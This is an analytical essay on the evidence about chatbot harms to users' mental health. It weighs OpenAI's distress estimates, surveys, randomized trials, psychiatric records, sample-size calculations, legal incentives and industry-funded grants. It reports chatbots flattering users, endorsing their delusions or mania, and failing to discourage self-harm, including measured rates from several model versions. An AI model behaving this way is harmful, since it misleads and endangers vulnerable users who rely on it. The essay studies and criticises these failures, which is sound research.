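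A sample of that size is large enough to find common patterns but small for studying rare ones. A sign that occurred in 0.07% of conversations would appear about 175 times. If a researcher then compared two versions of a model among users who talked to it late at night, only a handful of those cases might remain. A count of conversations also can't show whether many of them came from one person.

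None of these records shows that a chatbot caused the user's distress. The 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal intent could include people ChatGPT harmed, people it persuaded to call a friend, and people it did not affect.

### What users report

Surveys include people whose problems never appear in flagged messages, and they provide most of the evidence of benefit. In a study by RAND, an American research institute, 13.1% of young people had used a chatbot for mental health advice, including 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21. Of all the young people who had done so, 92.7% found the advice somewhat or very helpful, according to MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026).

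Many adults also use chatbots for emotional support. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature from its commission on technology and science, cites a Pew survey in which 14% of American adults used chatbots for companionship or emotional support. In a survey by Britain's AI Security Institute, about a third of respondents had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. Thirty-five percent of psychologists told the American Psychological Association that they had patients who used a chatbot as an additional mental health professional.

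The 92.7% figure is worth taking seriously, because many of those young people may have had nobody else to ask, or nobody they were willing to tell. But it measures satisfaction, which had misled OpenAI before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. An angry teenager may find advice very helpful when it tells him he is entirely in the right. The survey also didn't compare the advice with what the same people would have done otherwise, such as calling a therapist or searching social media.

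### Experiments with people

Randomized experiments can separate how a chatbot affects people from whether they like it. Cheng and colleagues did this for sycophancy in a 2026 paper in *Science*. They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They then had people discuss a personal conflict, in some cases a real one, with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. People who talked to the flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and said they were more likely to use it again.

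Because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, the flattery caused the difference. This is the clearest evidence that users can approve of a chatbot that affects them badly. The outcome was mild, though, and the researchers measured it soon after a conversation, so it is unclear how long the unwillingness to apologise lasts.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial in 2025. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people at the end. Participants chose how long to spend beyond the minimum, so this link is open to the same confounding as in any survey, even though the trial was randomized. Reports of the trial nevertheless often treat it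 as an effect of heavy use. All the participants used a chatbot, so the trial couldn't show how they would have felt without one. OpenAI staff were among the authors, and the company's cooperation gave the researchers usage records for people who had also answered questions about their lives, a combination outsiders rarely have.

Medical trials have a different weakness. The computer scientist Reiter points out in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that most trials examining harm from chatbots ask volunteers to pretend to be patients. People who are really ill care more about the answer, usually have their own ideas about what is wrong, and may hide symptoms out of embarrassment.

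Reiter describes an exception, a 2026 trial in which Brodeur and colleagues tested Google's diagnostic chatbot with 100 real patients. The patients used it to prepare for a medical appointment a few days later. Physicians watched every session and could stop it if they saw a risk of harm or emotional distress, but they stopped none. In three sessions the physician gave the patient extra safety information or corrected a minor error.

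This is good news, but 100 sessions are too few to rule out rare problems. If no serious problem occurs in 100 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean up to 30,000 serious problems in a million such sessions. The patients also had an appointment booked and a physician watching, so an error was unlikely to go uncorrected for long. Someone who asks ChatGPT about chest pain at midnight has neither safeguard. The trial is reasonable evidence for using such a chatbot inside a clinic, but much weaker evidence for using it as a replacement.

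### Health records

Psychiatric records come closest to showing serious outcomes in ordinary life. Olsen and colleagues (2026) searched clinical notes written at a Danish psychiatric service between September 2022 and June 2025 for mentions of chatbots. According to Reiter's summary, they found 38 cases in which chatbot use appeared to have done harm, for instance by reinforcing a delusion or mania. These were real patients who had chosen to use a chatbot, and a clinician had judged the matter serious enough to write down.

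Reiter puts the 38 cases at less than 0.1% of the patients who used the service in that period, which implies more than 38,000 patients. This percentage doesn't measure the risk of using a chatbot, because most of the patients may never have used one, especially in the early months, since the period begins before ChatGPT existed. If the service treated 40,000 people and 4,000 of them used chatbots, for example, the rate of recorded harm among chatbot users would be almost 1%, ten times the rate among all patients.

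Other features of the records would make the figure of 38 too low. A clinician can note chatbot use only if the patient or a relative mentions it, and few clinicians would have thought to ask in 2023. The records also miss people who came to harm without reaching a psychiatrist. On the other hand, 38 may be too high, because a patient whose delusion grew while talking to a chatbot might have got worse anyway. Patients whom a chatbot helped had less reason to mention it to a psychiatrist, so the notes are a poor source of evidence on benefits.

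The results also reflect only the products in use up to June 2025, when the notes end. That was two months after the sycophantic update to GPT-4o and before the changes that Transluce measured in newer models. A search of notes from 2026 might find fewer cases because the models have improved, or more because many more people use them and clinicians now know to ask.

To improve on this, Morrin proposes that clinicians file brief reports when they suspect that a chatbot played a part in an episode. Patients could consent to donate their transcripts, and researchers would link the reports and transcripts to later admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. The method is common in medicine, and Morrin expects it to move the debate from anecdotes to "denominators and effect sizes". To get a denominator, however, researchers would still need to know how many patients without an episode used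 a chatbot, and how much they used it.

### Why the findings can't simply be combined

These partial results can't be multiplied together to estimate harm. If 560,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI's classifiers suggest, and recent models reinforce delusions or mania in 2 to 36% of conversations, as in Transluce's tests, then between 11,000 and 200,000 people a week would have a delusion or manic state reinforced. However, Transluce chose difficult cases, so its rates may be too high for typical conversations. They may also be too low for conversations that last for weeks. OpenAI's classifiers flag some people who are well and miss others who are ill. Nobody knows how often a reply that reinforces a delusion makes the person worse.

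Harm and benefit are just as hard to weigh against each other, because researchers have measured them in different people and in different units. They drew the evidence of harm from psychiatric patients' notes and the evidence of benefit from young people's opinions in a survey. According to SmarterArticles, an August 2026 review of research on mental health harms concluded that it remains unclear how often even well-known failings such as sycophancy occur and how they affect users.

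People who accept this still disagree about what to do. Reiter reads the limited evidence as showing that chatbots are usually safe but harm a few people, mostly through their mental health, and thinks that someone who switches from TikTok to a chatbot for health information is probably better off. JCOTS also found little evidence of cause and effect across the population, but it recommended legislation because some users had suffered extreme harm and companies had not shown enough commitment to safety on their own. These positions are compatible, since a product can help most users and still need rules to protect the rest. How strict the rules should be depends on how many people are in each group. To count them, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after they started using a chatbot, along with similar people who never did.

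## Why such studies are few

Medical researchers routinely follow people before and after they start a treatment, but hardly anyone has done this with chatbot users. Such studies need records that developers hold, very large numbers of participants, and a product that stays the same long enough for its effects to be measured. The companies best placed to run them also have legal reasons to hesitate.

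### How much research there is

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of these, about one in eight, as research on safety and reliability. Separately, they searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They counted each paper toward an institution in proportion to its share of the paper's authors. On that basis, 67 of 1,527 company papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%) matched. These percentages are approximate, because an appendix gives smaller totals that would raise them to about 5% and 7%.

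A keyword search counts some papers that have little to do with harm and misses others that are relevant. Only 18% of the papers with financial keywords, and 26% of those with medical ones, were also about safety and reliability. The published keywords include "addictive" but not "addiction", and nothing for suicide, mental health or companion chatbots. Strauss and colleagues report that none of the roughly 22 papers on behaviour dealt with addiction or with relationships between people and chatbots, but their search could easily have missed some that did. The count of 1,178 is also uncertain, because an OpenAI model made the final selection from titles and abstracts, and 92 abstracts were missing.

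The sample also leaves out hospitals, universities outside the United States, and everything published since March 2025, including most of the studies of everyday use described above. The 4% and 6% are therefore a poor guide to how much research on everyday harm exists today. They are better read as one sign of a general tilt towards work done before release. Strauss and colleagues had two AI models sort the papers on testing, and the models classed only about 15 to 35% as dealing substantively with released products, though both left many papers unsorted. The tilt in company research has a wide influence because other researchers cited company papers an average of 78 times each, compared with 22 for university papers.

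### Companies hold the records

A developer has its users' conversations, safety incident reports and internal test results. Outsiders mostly have press reports of things that went wrong and a few collections of chats that became public by chance. Some universities work with developers, but Strauss and colleagues observe that these partnerships typically restrict access and require the company's approval before publication.

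Developers can study far more than outsiders can. OpenAI describes using AI reviewers to find problems across millions of real conversations in many languages. The reviewers quote the evidence and assess the effect on the user, and some of the problems they find seem to have been imperceptible to users. Outsiders can't find those cases by sending prompts to ChatGPT, however many they send.

Privacy is the most serious argument for keeping outsiders away from these records. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and every extra copy of a conversation could leak. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a lawsuit could force the company to hand over users' most sensitive chats (Smith, 2025). But Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some with sensitive personal information,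 to help improve OpenAI's models. If a company can arrange for people to read chats for product development, it could arrange access that is at least as careful for safety research.

A company that has the records may not examine them for harm. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that while some users were having delusional conversations for weeks, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Even when staff do look, there may be too few of them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved outsiders different levels of access to the data, with legal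 protection for those who share and study it.

### When a finding becomes evidence

A company can avoid creating evidence against itself by not studying a harm. In American lawsuits, each side has to share relevant documents with the other before trial, and a company's internal research can become the plaintiff's best evidence. The clearest examples come from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

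In a 2020 study by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). School districts suing Meta allege that it then ended the project without publishing the findings. GDN Online's *US court alleges Meta buried causal evidence of social media harm* reports that one employee worried that staying silent would resemble the tobacco industry's conduct over cigarettes. Meta's spokesman replied that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. The method may have been flawed, since people who give up Facebook know they have done so and may report feeling better because they expect to, but Meta could have answered that objection with a better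 study.

An October 2025 court order gives more direct evidence of lawyers' influence. In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Yvonne Williams of D.C. Superior Court examined four internal Meta documents from November 2022 to July 2023, when the company already faced a large federal lawsuit over teenagers' mental health. In two of them, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of their research showing that Meta knew teenage users were developmentally vulnerable. The stated reason was that government investigators could use those findings. A third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk. The fourth recounted legal advice about a presentation to executives on harmful content that teenagers saw.

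Williams ruled that Meta could not keep these documents secret as communications with its lawyers, because there was probable cause to believe that Meta had sought their advice to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She expressly did not decide whether Meta had done so. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

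Other courts have not settled the matter. In January 2026, a federal judge in California held that the same exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). The D.C. Court of Appeals left Williams's order standing in July, but only because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta. These rulings concern whether the documents should stay secret. Meta did not dispute before Williams that the messages were genuine, although they are researchers' accounts of what lawyers told them. The concern about documents extends beyond Meta. The Chamber's brief, *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, cites a guide for company lawyers titled "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell".

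Juries have since shown how expensive such documents can be. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury awarded $375 million against Meta, and a California jury awarded $6 million against Meta and Google. Carter (2026), in *Social Media’s Courtroom Losses May Not Last*, doubts that either verdict will survive an appeal. In August, the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to remedy the harm (Gil, 2026, *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*). A former Facebook executive who testified in both trials told CNBC that Meta's internal findings seemed to contradict what it told the public. The CNBC article, which appears on Currier's blog, adds that Meta had begun restricting its research teams a few years earlier, after the researcher Frances Haugen became a whistleblower.

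AI developers may be more exposed to legal liability than Meta. *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) points out that they lack the legal protections that shielded web platforms for decades. (Most of the $42 billion concerns privacy, not research on harm.) Social media companies could argue that they merely hosted what other people wrote. That defence is probably unavailable to AI developers because a chatbot's words come from the developer's own model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield*. Several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 over possible harm to users. The company said it would respond "constructively" and already had protections in place (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

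None of this proves that OpenAI or any other AI developer has avoided a study for legal reasons. OpenAI has published some unwelcome results. It released its estimates of users in distress and took part in the trial with MIT that linked heavy use to loneliness. By October 2026 it had also released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). Ordinary disagreement inside a company can also stall research. After the MIT trial, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed for months, according to the same New York Times investigation (also carried by the MIT Media Lab).

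The law can also punish ignorance. A company that refuses to look may have to explain why it missed something it should have known, while one that finds a problem and fixes it has a good defence. The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026) describes a federal case in which the plaintiffs allege that Meta and other platforms knew about risks to children and pressed ahead anyway. The incentive not to look is therefore probably strongest for harms that would be expensive to fix. A developer has much more to lose by checking whether the features that keep people talking make them ill than by checking whether its chatbot displays the right hotline number.

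### Testing from outside

Outsiders without company records can still test the product. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether health chatbots give different people different answers, and whether they flatter users who hold mistaken beliefs. They created simulated users who differed in location, browsing context, beliefs and social circumstances, and turned established questionnaires on subjects such as vaccination into conversations, but they ran into five barriers.

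Choosing the questions was hard because factual questions produced much the same answer for everyone and did not reveal flattery that emerged only over several messages. For example, a chatbot may give sound advice when someone first mentions chest pain, then agree with the person after they repeatedly insist that it is nothing.

The researchers also couldn't tell which facts about a user affected the answers. ChatGPT and similar products may use location, cookies, earlier chats or subscription type, but the companies don't disclose which of these matter. If two accounts get different replies to the same question about a vaccine, the cause could be the users' apparent beliefs, their locations or chance.

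A third problem was running enough tests. Terms of service restrict automated testing of the websites, and companies use rate limits and bot detection to stop it. Researchers who automate their tests anyway may lose their accounts or be sued. The API is easier to use, but it can leave out the personalization that the researchers wanted to study.

Even when the researchers could collect the replies, judging them was difficult. A reply can be factually correct and still reassure someone who ought to see a doctor. Human reviewers struggle to score such replies consistently. AI judges are faster, but one trained to prefer agreeable answers may give high scores to the very replies that worry researchers.

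Finally, companies changed the products without notice or a traceable version number. A team that records a dangerous reply in March may be unable to reproduce it in April, and then can't tell whether the company fixed the fault or the model happened to answer differently that day.

Gorijavolu and colleagues don't give the number of tests they attempted or lost, so it is hard to tell how much each barrier limited their work. Some teams have got past the restrictions by working by hand, but Kirgis and colleagues managed only 28 conversations on the ChatGPT website this way. Developers could remove three of the barriers by disclosing which user details affect replies, publishing version numbers and permitting tests. Writing realistic conversations and judging the replies would still be difficult even if developers cooperated fully.

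### Products that change during a study

OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o about three days after making it available to all users. No university could have approved a study in that time, let alone recruited participants.

Versions that stay available longer cause a similar problem because developers keep updating them. Suppose a team spends six months on ethical approval and recruitment, follows people for a year and takes another six months to analyse and publish the results. GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year. At that pace, the developer would release about ten updates before the results appeared.

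Some updates change the behaviour that researchers are measuring. OpenAI reported in 2026 that giving ChatGPT summaries of earlier safety-related context improved its safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases, and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. Suppose the old version doubled users' risk of a crisis and the new one had no effect on it. If the update came halfway through a trial, researchers would measure about 1.5 times the baseline risk, which is wrong for both versions. The developer could fairly object that the result doesn't describe its current product, but without another study, nobody would know whether the update had removed the harm.

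Clinical trials avoid this by specifying the drug and dose, or the version of a device. If developers disclosed chatbot versions, researchers could at least record which one was behind each conversation and analyse the versions separately. Some findings should outlast any particular model. Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer a chatbot that flatters them, and an update to ChatGPT won't change the part of that finding that is about people. Estimates of how often a chatbot does harm will go out of date much sooner.

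### Rare harms and very large trials

Even with a stable product and full access, a trial may need more people than anyone can recruit. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people who don't use a chatbot suffer a certain serious harm each year, and using one doubles the risk to 2 in 10,000. Researchers randomly assign people to use the chatbot or not, and follow them for a year. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group, *n*, is:

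*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the risk without the chatbot and *p*₂ the risk with it. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that if the chatbot made no difference, the trial would wrongly find one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. With *p*₁ = 0.0001 and *p*₂ = 0.0002, the calculation is:

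*n* = 7.84 × (0.00009999 + 0.00019996) ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

The trial would need about 470,000 people, nearly 480 times as many as the OpenAI and MIT trial. Researchers would expect about 47 cases among chatbot users and 24 among the other participants. Yet if a billion people used the chatbot, the same doubling of risk would harm an extra 100,000 people a year.

The number needed falls quickly when the harm is more common:

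| Risk without the chatbot | Risk with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2 in 10 | About 200 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | About 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | About 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | About 235,000 |

Real trials of rare harms would probably need to be even larger than those in the table. If the chatbot raised the risk by 20% instead of doubling it, each group would need about 4.3 million people. Chatbots are also so widespread that some people assigned to avoid them would use them anyway. If a fifth of the comparison group did so, detecting a doubled risk would take about 392,000 people per group instead of 235,000.

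Other designs need far fewer participants. In a case-control study, researchers start with people who have already suffered the harm and compare their earlier chatbot use with that of similar people who haven't. If half the population uses the chatbot and it doubles the risk, about two-thirds of the people harmed will be users, compared with half of the others. By the same formula, the study would then need about 134 people in each group. Researchers would need a population of roughly 900,000 to find that many cases in a year, but would need detailed information on only 268 people. The design's main weakness is that chatbot use is hard to establish, because patients may not remember it or may not want to disclose it.

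Linked health records can cover everyone in a health system. If 1 million of a system's 5 million patients used the chatbot, researchers would expect about 200 cases among the users, compared with the 100 that would be normal for a group of that size. Such a difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But confounding can still bias both linked-record studies and case-control studies.

Researchers can run a randomized trial by recruiting people at higher risk and giving a random half of them an extra safeguard, such as reminders to take a break. If the safeguard cut the risk from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100, about 2,300 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

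A developer can also use its A/B tests to randomize more people than anyone else can. 470,000 people would be about 0.04% of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI could compare two versions of the product this way, but it would still have to find out which of those people had been harmed.

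## Research paid for by AI companies

Finding out which users were harmed requires interviewing people or examining their medical records. Universities and hospitals are better at both than software companies, and a developer can pay them to do it. Since December 2025, OpenAI has offered outside researchers up to $7 million through two grant programmes, one on mental health and one on teenagers. No law requires such grants, so the company decides how much to give, which subjects to cover and which applicants to fund. OpenAI does not offer researchers any of its usage data through either programme.

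### From call to publication

OpenAI announced the first programme on 1 December 2025 in *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025). Researchers had 18 days to apply, and OpenAI received more than 1,000 applications. By 28 January 2026 it had notified the winners, though it did not name them in its announcement. On the application page, OpenAI (2025) set grants at $5,000 to $100,000 each. If the company spent the full $2 million, it made between 20 and 400 grants. If every grant was $100,000, about 2% of applicants received one.

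OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) opened a larger programme, on users aged 13 to 17.

| | Mental health | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 1 December 2025 | 8 September 2026 |
| Total | Up to $2 million | Up to $5 million |
| Each grant | $5,000 to $100,000 | Up to $1 million |
| Time to apply | 18 days | 4 weeks |
| Who chooses | Internal researchers and experts | Internal experts and advisors |
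| Expected results | Papers, datasets, classifications of model behaviour, prototypes | Interim update in early 2027, then a final report |
| Publication | No stated rule | Encouraged but not required |
| Usage data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The two programmes also cover different questions. For the first, OpenAI suggested nine topics, such as how people express distress in different languages, whether safeguards work with slang, and what tone suits adolescents. Most concern a chatbot's replies and none covers how often users come to harm, although applicants could propose other topics. The teenage programme includes topics about the users themselves, such as how teenagers' patterns of use relate to their development, friendships and emotional health.

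OpenAI's panel judges proposals for research on teenagers partly on whether they complement the company's internal research, and may prefer studies that involve ChatGPT. It also looks for projects that can produce trustworthy findings, whether or not these favour AI companies. Applicants must show they can recruit or reach the people they want to study. A team that wants to know how long teenagers spend on ChatGPT at night will therefore probably have to ask them, or persuade them to share their chats.

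OpenAI promised to notify the winners by 13 November 2026, but no public list seems to have appeared by early December. Some winners from the first programme have identified themselves. Hamilton Morrin, who argued that safety tests should follow users over weeks, leads an OpenAI-funded project on mental health harms associated with AI, according to King's College London.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) credits the same programme, and its results are not especially flattering to OpenAI. The researchers took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and had a range of models write new replies. Behaviours such as endorsing a delusion appeared in 32% of the scored replies from GPT-4 Turbo, about 50% from the later GPT-4o and 16% from the much newer GPT-5.4. Longer histories made some behaviours worse.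 When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%.

The team deliberately chose harmful conversations, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. It got the chats from users. With OpenAI's records, it could have searched a much larger group of users' chats for similar conversations and estimated how common they are.

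### Institutes with industry backing

Companies also fund organisations that choose their own research questions. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which tested ChatGPT's teenage accounts, is the largest example described here. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, puts its annual budget at $20 million, four times the total for OpenAI's teenage programme. When it launched the institute in May 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) named Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest as its industry-related funders. The others were wealthy individuals and the Walton Family Foundation, and Common Sense Media has since added more, including the Bezos Family Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation. It doesn't publish how much each funder gives, so outsiders can't tell whether the institute could afford to lose one whose product it had criticised.

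The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that controls the company, OpenAI Group PBC. The company pays for and runs both grant programmes. Foundation money is at least one step removed from the staff who build ChatGPT and might want research that fits their plans. But much of the foundation's wealth is its stake in the company, so a finding that damaged ChatGPT's reputation could make the foundation poorer. Common Sense Media sensibly lists the foundation under industry, alongside Anthropic, which gives as a company.

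The institute keeps editorial control and bars current employees and affiliates of its funders and partner organisations from its advisory board. Bruce Reed, who leads Common Sense Media's work on AI, told Hendrix that the companies have no say in the tests, the results or the decision to publish. These rules protect individual findings fairly well, but they protect less against gradual pressure, because a funder that dislikes a run of bad ratings can stop paying.

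Common Sense Media also has a political alliance with OpenAI, whose products it rates. In January 2026, the two announced joint support for a California ballot measure on children's AI safety, which merged two competing proposals (Common Sense Media, 2026). Reed says that the institute won't do advocacy, but its parent organisation will. Nothing suggests that the alliance changed a rating, but it gives Common Sense Media another reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

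The institute's record so far is reassuring. In October 2026 it published a critical report on ChatGPT's teenage accounts while the OpenAI Foundation was a funder. The funding did not include access to usage data, so the institute couldn't check the figures OpenAI gave in reply. Common Sense Media's product ratings are weaker evidence. Hendrix reports that it rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk", compared with "high risk" for a Google Gemini product for schools and "unacceptable risk" for Grok. He published this list only two weeks after the institute's launch, so it probably reflects work from before the institute existed.

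The institute models its ratings on car crash tests. Hajdari, in *Margrethe Vestager backs new AI Safety Institute for children*, questions whether that can work for products that keep changing. This difficulty would remain no matter who paid for the tests.

Grants can also pass through intermediaries. Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing New Research Initiative Focused on AI and Youth Safety* (2026) describes research at Harvard supported by a Common Sense Media fund. The centre doesn't state the amount or name the fund's original donors, so readers can't tell whether any of the money came from an AI company. A scientist there could accurately disclose the fund's support without revealing whether an AI company had contributed to it.

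The Child Mind Institute, an American children's mental health charity, has a more specific project with support from the OpenAI Foundation. The institute's *New project will develop tools to study youth mental health* describes a year of work to find signs that researchers can use to track young people's mental health while they use chatbots. The researchers will combine clinical assessments, digital journals, measures of behaviour, and chat histories with identifying details removed. This would connect what a chatbot wrote with how a child was doing, which few studies have done. The institute doesn't say where the chat histories will come from.

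It says that it developed the project independently, will carry it out alone and will share all the data. Full sharing would let other researchers check the results, but it may be difficult. Moore and colleagues released only short excerpts from the conversations they studied, because they could not reliably remove identifying details from longer ones. Children's chats will need at least as much care.

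### The charge of grantwashing

Matias and Epps (2025), in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, criticised the mental health programme less than three weeks after it opened. They define grantwashing as committing a small sum to research that will fail because the company withholds what the research needs. They argue that, whatever OpenAI's intentions, small grants pay for weak studies with uncertain results, and uncertainty about a harm helps a company that wants to avoid liability for it.

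Matias and Epps put the median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 at $642,918, more than six times OpenAI's maximum. Suppose it costs $500 to recruit and follow each participant. A $100,000 grant would then pay for 200 people, or 100 in each of two groups. If a chatbot raised the risk of some harm from 5% to 10%, a study of that size would have about a 27% chance of detecting the increase. Otherwise, the researchers would report no significant difference, and the company could quote that result.

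Matias and Epps argue that money alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI was withholding what would help researchers most, its records of how people use its products. They argue that a well-designed programme could give researchers access to these records while protecting users' privacy, and that OpenAI does not need to wait for a regulator to order one.

The longest-lasting harm from company grants may be to the scientists who accept them. Matias and Epps found in their own research that grieving families who blame a technology company refuse to talk to scientists who take its money. Courts and lawmakers will also question the integrity of an expert witness with such a grant. A scientist could lose their trust over $5,000, while the company gains whether or not the study finds anything. Matias and Epps point to Meta, which in 2019 gave six scientists $50,000 each to study safety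 and well-being on Instagram. Meta's own researchers later came under pressure to limit the company's liability. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the documents in the court ruling they cite date from 2022 and 2023 and don't show what Meta wanted from the grants.

The 2026 grants partly address the complaint about size. At $500 a person, $1 million would pay for 2,000 people, and the same study would have about a 99% chance of detecting the doubled risk. The grants would still be too small for studying rare harms. Detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 would take about 47,000 people and cost more than $23 million. A case-control study would be far cheaper, but without usage data it would be much less reliable.

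Even the comparison with public grants is less favourable than it first appears. Matias and Epps don't state whether their median covers one year or a whole project. The National Institutes of Health usually report grant sizes by year, and their standard research grant can run for up to five years. If the median is annual, a typical five-year project would receive about $3.2 million, three times OpenAI's new maximum. OpenAI also caps overheads at 10% for grantees in the teenage programme, well below what American universities usually charge on federal grants, so a university may have to cover the rest.

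*DelusionEval* partly answers the claim that small grants inevitably produce inconclusive work. Testing replies is cheap, so a modest grant can help pay for a useful test. Matias and Epps have a much stronger case about studies of people, which need many participants and long follow-up. Company grants are also quick. OpenAI went from announcement to decisions in about two months, while a federal grant can easily take most of a year. *DelusionEval* appeared about seven months after the awards.

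There is also some evidence against the prediction about trust. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm, including four deaths by suicide, collected by the Human Line Project, a support group. About two-thirds involved ChatGPT. Two of the researchers disclose OpenAI funding for other work, but the Human Line Project still shared its data, and its chief executive is a co-author. So at least one organisation close to the people affected is willing to work with scientists who take OpenAI's money. The families may feel differently, and the researchers never had their contact details.

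The larger grants do not resolve the complaint about data. Matias and Epps propose that companies give 3 to 5% of their research budgets to independent safety science, but more money alone would not give researchers access to the companies' records either.

### What sponsorship does to results

Medicine has the best evidence on how sponsors affect research, because companies pay for many drug trials and other researchers often study the same drugs. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable efficacy results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 of every 100 other studies reported favourable efficacy results, about 64 of every 100 company-funded studies would.

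Differences in study methods, as usually checked, did not explain the gap. Company-funded trials were about as sound as others on most measures, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The bias may therefore enter through choices those checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. Companies may also pick more promising products to test, which would produce some of the gap without any bias.

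These figures don't apply directly to chatbot research. A drug company often designs its own trial and holds the data, while OpenAI's grantees design their own studies. Safety research is also mostly about harm, and the review could combine only four papers on harms, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference. Company money probably has some influence on chatbot research, but nobody has measured how much.

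Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt, and it helps readers decide which parts of a study to check. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) discloses that a British government fund paid for the simulated conversations, that Microsoft paid for the part with human annotators, and that the author who carried out that part works for Microsoft. A sceptical reader therefore knows to examine the annotations first, though disclosure does not correct any errors in them.

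Preregistration goes further by having researchers publicly record their question, main outcome and analysis before they see any results. A team that measures 20 unrelated outcomes has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect of a chatbot that does nothing, and without preregistration the team can write its paper about that one. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large American heart trials from before and after registration became standard. Of the 30 from before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, and 2 of the 25 that followed did. Other changes in research may have contributed. Public money supported these trials, so researchers evidently don't need a commercial sponsor to favour good news. OpenAI doesn't list preregistration as a requirement in either programme.

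Registering a study does not ensure that its results are published. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared 74 trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the versions published in journals. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. Doctors who read only the journals would therefore have seen positive results in 94% of trials, when the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

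A right to publish freely prevents a sponsor from blocking a paper, but a researcher who hopes for another grant may still choose not to publish an awkward result. A duty to publish removes that choice. OpenAI strongly encourages grantees to publish their research on teenagers, but it has not publicly promised that they can do so without its approval, and the grant agreement may impose further terms.

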